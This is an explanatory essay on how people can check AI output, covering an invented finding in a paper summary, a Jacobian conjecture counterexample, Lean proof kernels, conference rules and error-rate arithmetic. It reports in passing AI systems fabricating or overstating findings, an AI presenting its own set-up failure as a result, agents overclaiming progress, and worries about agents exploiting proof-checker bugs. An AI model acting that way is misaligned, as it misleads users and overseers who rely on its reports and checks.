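In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper, and the summary included a finding that poetry improves memory by 27%. He knew at once that this was false because he had written the paper, as he recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026). The paper described workshops in Manchester and Bristol where people wrote poems about environmental change. Nobody had measured memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year.

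Illingworth thinks that if the paper had been someone else's, he could not have told from the summary alone that the claim was false. The summary was well written, and an exact percentage made it look checked. His knowledge was also much more specific than ordinary expertise. Another specialist in poetry and science might have found the claim surprising but could easily have assumed it was a finding they had missed.

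He says that such inventions have since become much rarer in his own use. Instead, he now gets summaries of real papers that claim more than the papers do, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the texts did. These errors resemble the misuse of *Perconti* in the Delaware brief. The source exists, so a quick search seems to confirm the claim, and readers will see the difference only if they open the source.

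Illingworth now asks for the original source of every number and statement he plans to repeat, and estimates that opening a source to check a figure takes about two minutes. He wrote about the 27% because it made a good story. Most people who catch a chatbot's error correct it without reporting it, and those who miss one don't know there is anything to report, so there is no count of either group to compare with Charlotin's 2,334.

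## Checking the answer instead of understanding the model

Illingworth caught the invented 27% only because he had written the paper. Other answers include everything a stranger needs to check them, so it doesn't matter whether they came from a language model, a professor or a guess.

The clearest recent example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. It concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Such a map is reversible near a point if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the slopes of the formulas, is not zero there. According to the conjecture, a map that is reversible near every point is also reversible as a whole, so two starting points never lead to the same result. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that he had found with Claude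 Fable. It turns x, y and z into three other numbers:

first number = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second number = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third number = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The starting points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all lead to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the third formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm the rest. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some calculus or a moment with algebra software. The shared result and the constant determinant together refute the conjecture in three dimensions.

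In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao called this an "extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder, because 1,329 coefficients had to be zero for the determinant to be the same everywhere. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. On the day of the announcement, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

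People who checked the map needed subject knowledge, because they had to know what the conjecture says. They did not need to know how Fable works, and even if they had known, they would still have had to do the arithmetic.

Asking a chatbot would have been a much worse check. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that its author asked Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open, presumably because its training text ended before July.

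### What a proof checker guarantees

Counterexamples are among the easiest mathematical results to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the results. Most of the others are general proofs, which a single bad step can ruin. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

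About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. In Lean, the writer must spell out every definition and step precisely enough for a computer to follow. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. If a plus should have been a minus, some later step will not follow, and the kernel will reject the proof however well it reads.

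Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now use it to verify their own mathematics papers in Lean. He chose Lean mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean's kernel has already checked.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious ones in many years, until AI models became very good at finding them. Some users then worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless explicitly told to.

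Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, because two separately written programs are unlikely to have the same bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it accepts only mathematics consistent with standard set theory, assuming that set theory is itself consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. A bug in the compiler, the software that turns its code into a working program, could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in a language with a different compiler.

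In November, Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and mathematicians checked it with a program called con-leche. An AI had written both the proof and con-leche, but the mathematicians did not need to understand how that AI worked to be confident in the proof.

### What people still have to read

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement is the one they meant.

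Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove it.

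A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally restricts the theorem to exponents that are both at least 3 and at most 2. No such exponents exist, so the statement is trivially true, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

Someone who knows Lean can usually spot such slips in a short statement, but some statements rely on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions its statement relies on take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the harder ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable if a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but a successful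 proof would not reveal a slip that made the theorem easier to prove.

A reader may also assume that the code covers more than it does. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company describes the code as formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. A reader who checks only that the code passes makes the same mistake as a lawyer who confirms that a case exists without reading it.

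Running the kernel can also be hard. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he found 13 million lines of code and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Software tests and the cases they miss

Programmers usually check code with tests rather than proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. The programmer does not need to know who or what wrote the code, but the test covers only that input.

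Suppose a chatbot writes a function that counts every fourth year as a leap year. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099 but is wrong about 2100, which will not be a leap year. A programmer who knows the calendar rules would test 2100 first, while one who doesn't might test ten ordinary years and trust the function.

A proof could cover every year at once, but it shows that the function is correct only if the definition of a leap year is right. If the programmer defines a leap year as any year divisible by four, Lean will accept a proof that the faulty function matches the faulty definition. Tests have a similar weakness when a chatbot writes both the code and the tests, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both. It helps to take some of the expected answers from another source, such as a published calendar.

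### Correct papers whose authors may not understand them

A proof can be correct even if the people who submit it don't understand it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has written new rules for its 2027 meeting with this in mind. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI now makes it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers fear many mediocre papers, and talks by speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two meetings, even though it limits each author to five.

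STOC requires all authors to be human, give their names, take full responsibility for the paper and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but an author must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof.

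The rules test subject knowledge and don't require authors to know how language models work. A video is a fairly weak test because an author can rehearse a chatbot's explanation and nobody can interrupt to ask a question. But as well as knowing whether a theorem is true, the organisers want speakers who can explain why it matters and what to try next, and a proof checker can't test that.

### Work that someone has to grade by hand

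Much office work has no equivalent of a kernel. Epoch AI had people grade AI models' results on tasks from its own work against the standard it sets for its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard test scores.

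Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round used 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed that the 22% was accurate, but it took somebody who understands experiments to see that the figure reflected the set-up more than the models' abilities.

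Hong and colleagues point out that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because a person has to find and fix each mistake. The graders were judging whether AI could do their own organisation's work, which might have made them strict. But they dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

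People can measure the results of some open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", but a reader who has the measurement can ignore such claims.

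### When a check is worth its cost

Most users have neither a kernel nor a team of graders, and they can't check everything. Ibrahim and colleagues argued that people decide whether to rely on a model partly by how likely they think it is to be right and partly by what is at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people with limited time and attention may accept an answer without verifying it when checking would take more effort than they can spare. Skipping a check can be sensible, and a simple rule shows when:

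check if chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $200, the expected loss is $10, so a $4 check is worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $2 and the check costs more than it saves. The check breaks even when the chance of error is 2%.

This assumes that the check catches every error and that catching an error prevents the whole loss. In the first example, a check that catches only half of the errors saves $5 on average, which still exceeds its $4 cost. A check that catches only a third saves about $3.33, so it isn't worth doing. Looking up whether a cited court case exists, without reading it, is an example of a partial check.

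Higher stakes make more checks worthwhile, so the rule would also explain why the person in Ryser's survey trusted an answer less when it had to be correct. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, Illingworth's two minutes to open a source cost $1. If repeating a false figure would do $100 of damage, opening the source is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1%.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 4.5% of the individual claims made by GPT-5 with search were incorrect. If errors were independent, an answer with 20 claims would have a 60% chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the true chance lower, but a user should still check the claims that matter most.

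### Estimating the chance of an error

Users can estimate how often a chatbot is wrong by checking a sample of its answers, but 30 correct answers in a row don't show that it is very reliable. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), and one that is wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance. The usual statistical standard rules out an error rate only if it would produce 30 correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time, so the chatbot's error rate could still be nearly 10%.

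| Answers checked, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For samples of 30 or more, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives almost the same figures. If the user does find errors, the estimate is still rough. Three errors in 30 answers suggest an error rate of 10%, but a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27% is plausible.

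The highest plausible rate is not the best guess. A simple estimate, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, is

estimated error rate = (errors found + 1) ÷ (answers checked + 2)

It first assumes that every error rate is equally likely, which is probably too pessimistic for a current chatbot. After 30 correct answers, it estimates an error rate of about 3%. With $200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6, so the $4 check is still worthwhile. After 48 correct answers, the estimate falls to 2% and the user breaks even on the check. Someone who can't afford to lose the $200 could use the table's more cautious figures.

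The sample has to be random, or at least not chosen for convenience. A user who checks only suspicious answers will probably find more errors than usual, and one who checks only familiar topics will probably find fewer, as Magnus did with inductive risk. Checking every tenth answer avoids both problems. The user also has to check each sampled answer against a source or a result, because thirty answers that merely sounded right are not evidence that the model is reliable.

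Users should keep a separate record of errors for each kind of task. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot 90 questions about converting measurements and 10 about building regulations, and it gets 1% of the conversions and 20% of the regulations wrong. If each missed error costs $200 and each check costs $4, a builder who knows only the overall error rate of 2.9% would check every answer, at a cost of $400. With separate records, the builder would check only the answers about regulations, which would cost $40. The expected loss from unchecked conversions is $180, for a total of $220.

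Users should start a new record when the developer updates the model. In Epoch's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. In November their successors scored 82% and 65%, so one update may have helped a lot on this kind of work and the other hardly at all. Updates can also make a model worse, as one did when it made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering. The old record still gives a reasonable first guess, but a few dozen new checks are better evidence.

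### Asking again and asking another model

Asking the same question again takes little effort and can expose errors that a model makes up anew each time, as with Kalai's birthday. If a chatbot picked birthdays at random, two of its answers would match only once in 365 attempts. But a model can also repeat the same error, and Claude would probably have denied the Jacobian counterexample in every new chat until it searched the web. Asking again in the same chat is an even weaker check, as Brooks's many requests for a reality check showed.

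A model from another company is a better check, but it may make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. More capable models may therefore be less useful for checking each other than their scores suggest.

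Suppose, for example, that two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, that both are wrong on 12 questions, and that they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 12.

| First model's answer | Second model agrees | Second model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong (20) | 7 | 13 |

When the models disagree, the first model's answer is wrong 62% of the time, so these are the best answers to check if there isn't time to check them all. When they agree, the first model's answer is still wrong 9% of the time. If a wrong answer costs $200, the expected loss is $18, so a $4 check is still worthwhile. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4 questions, and about 2 errors would go unnoticed.

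Asking a model to grade its own answer is also unreliable. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. It is more useful to ask a model for something the user can check, such as the page that supports a figure or a test that the code might fail. Taylor, for example, has AI translate his proofs into Lean. Lean's kernel rejects the proof if the model gets a step wrong, though Taylor still has to read the statement being proved.
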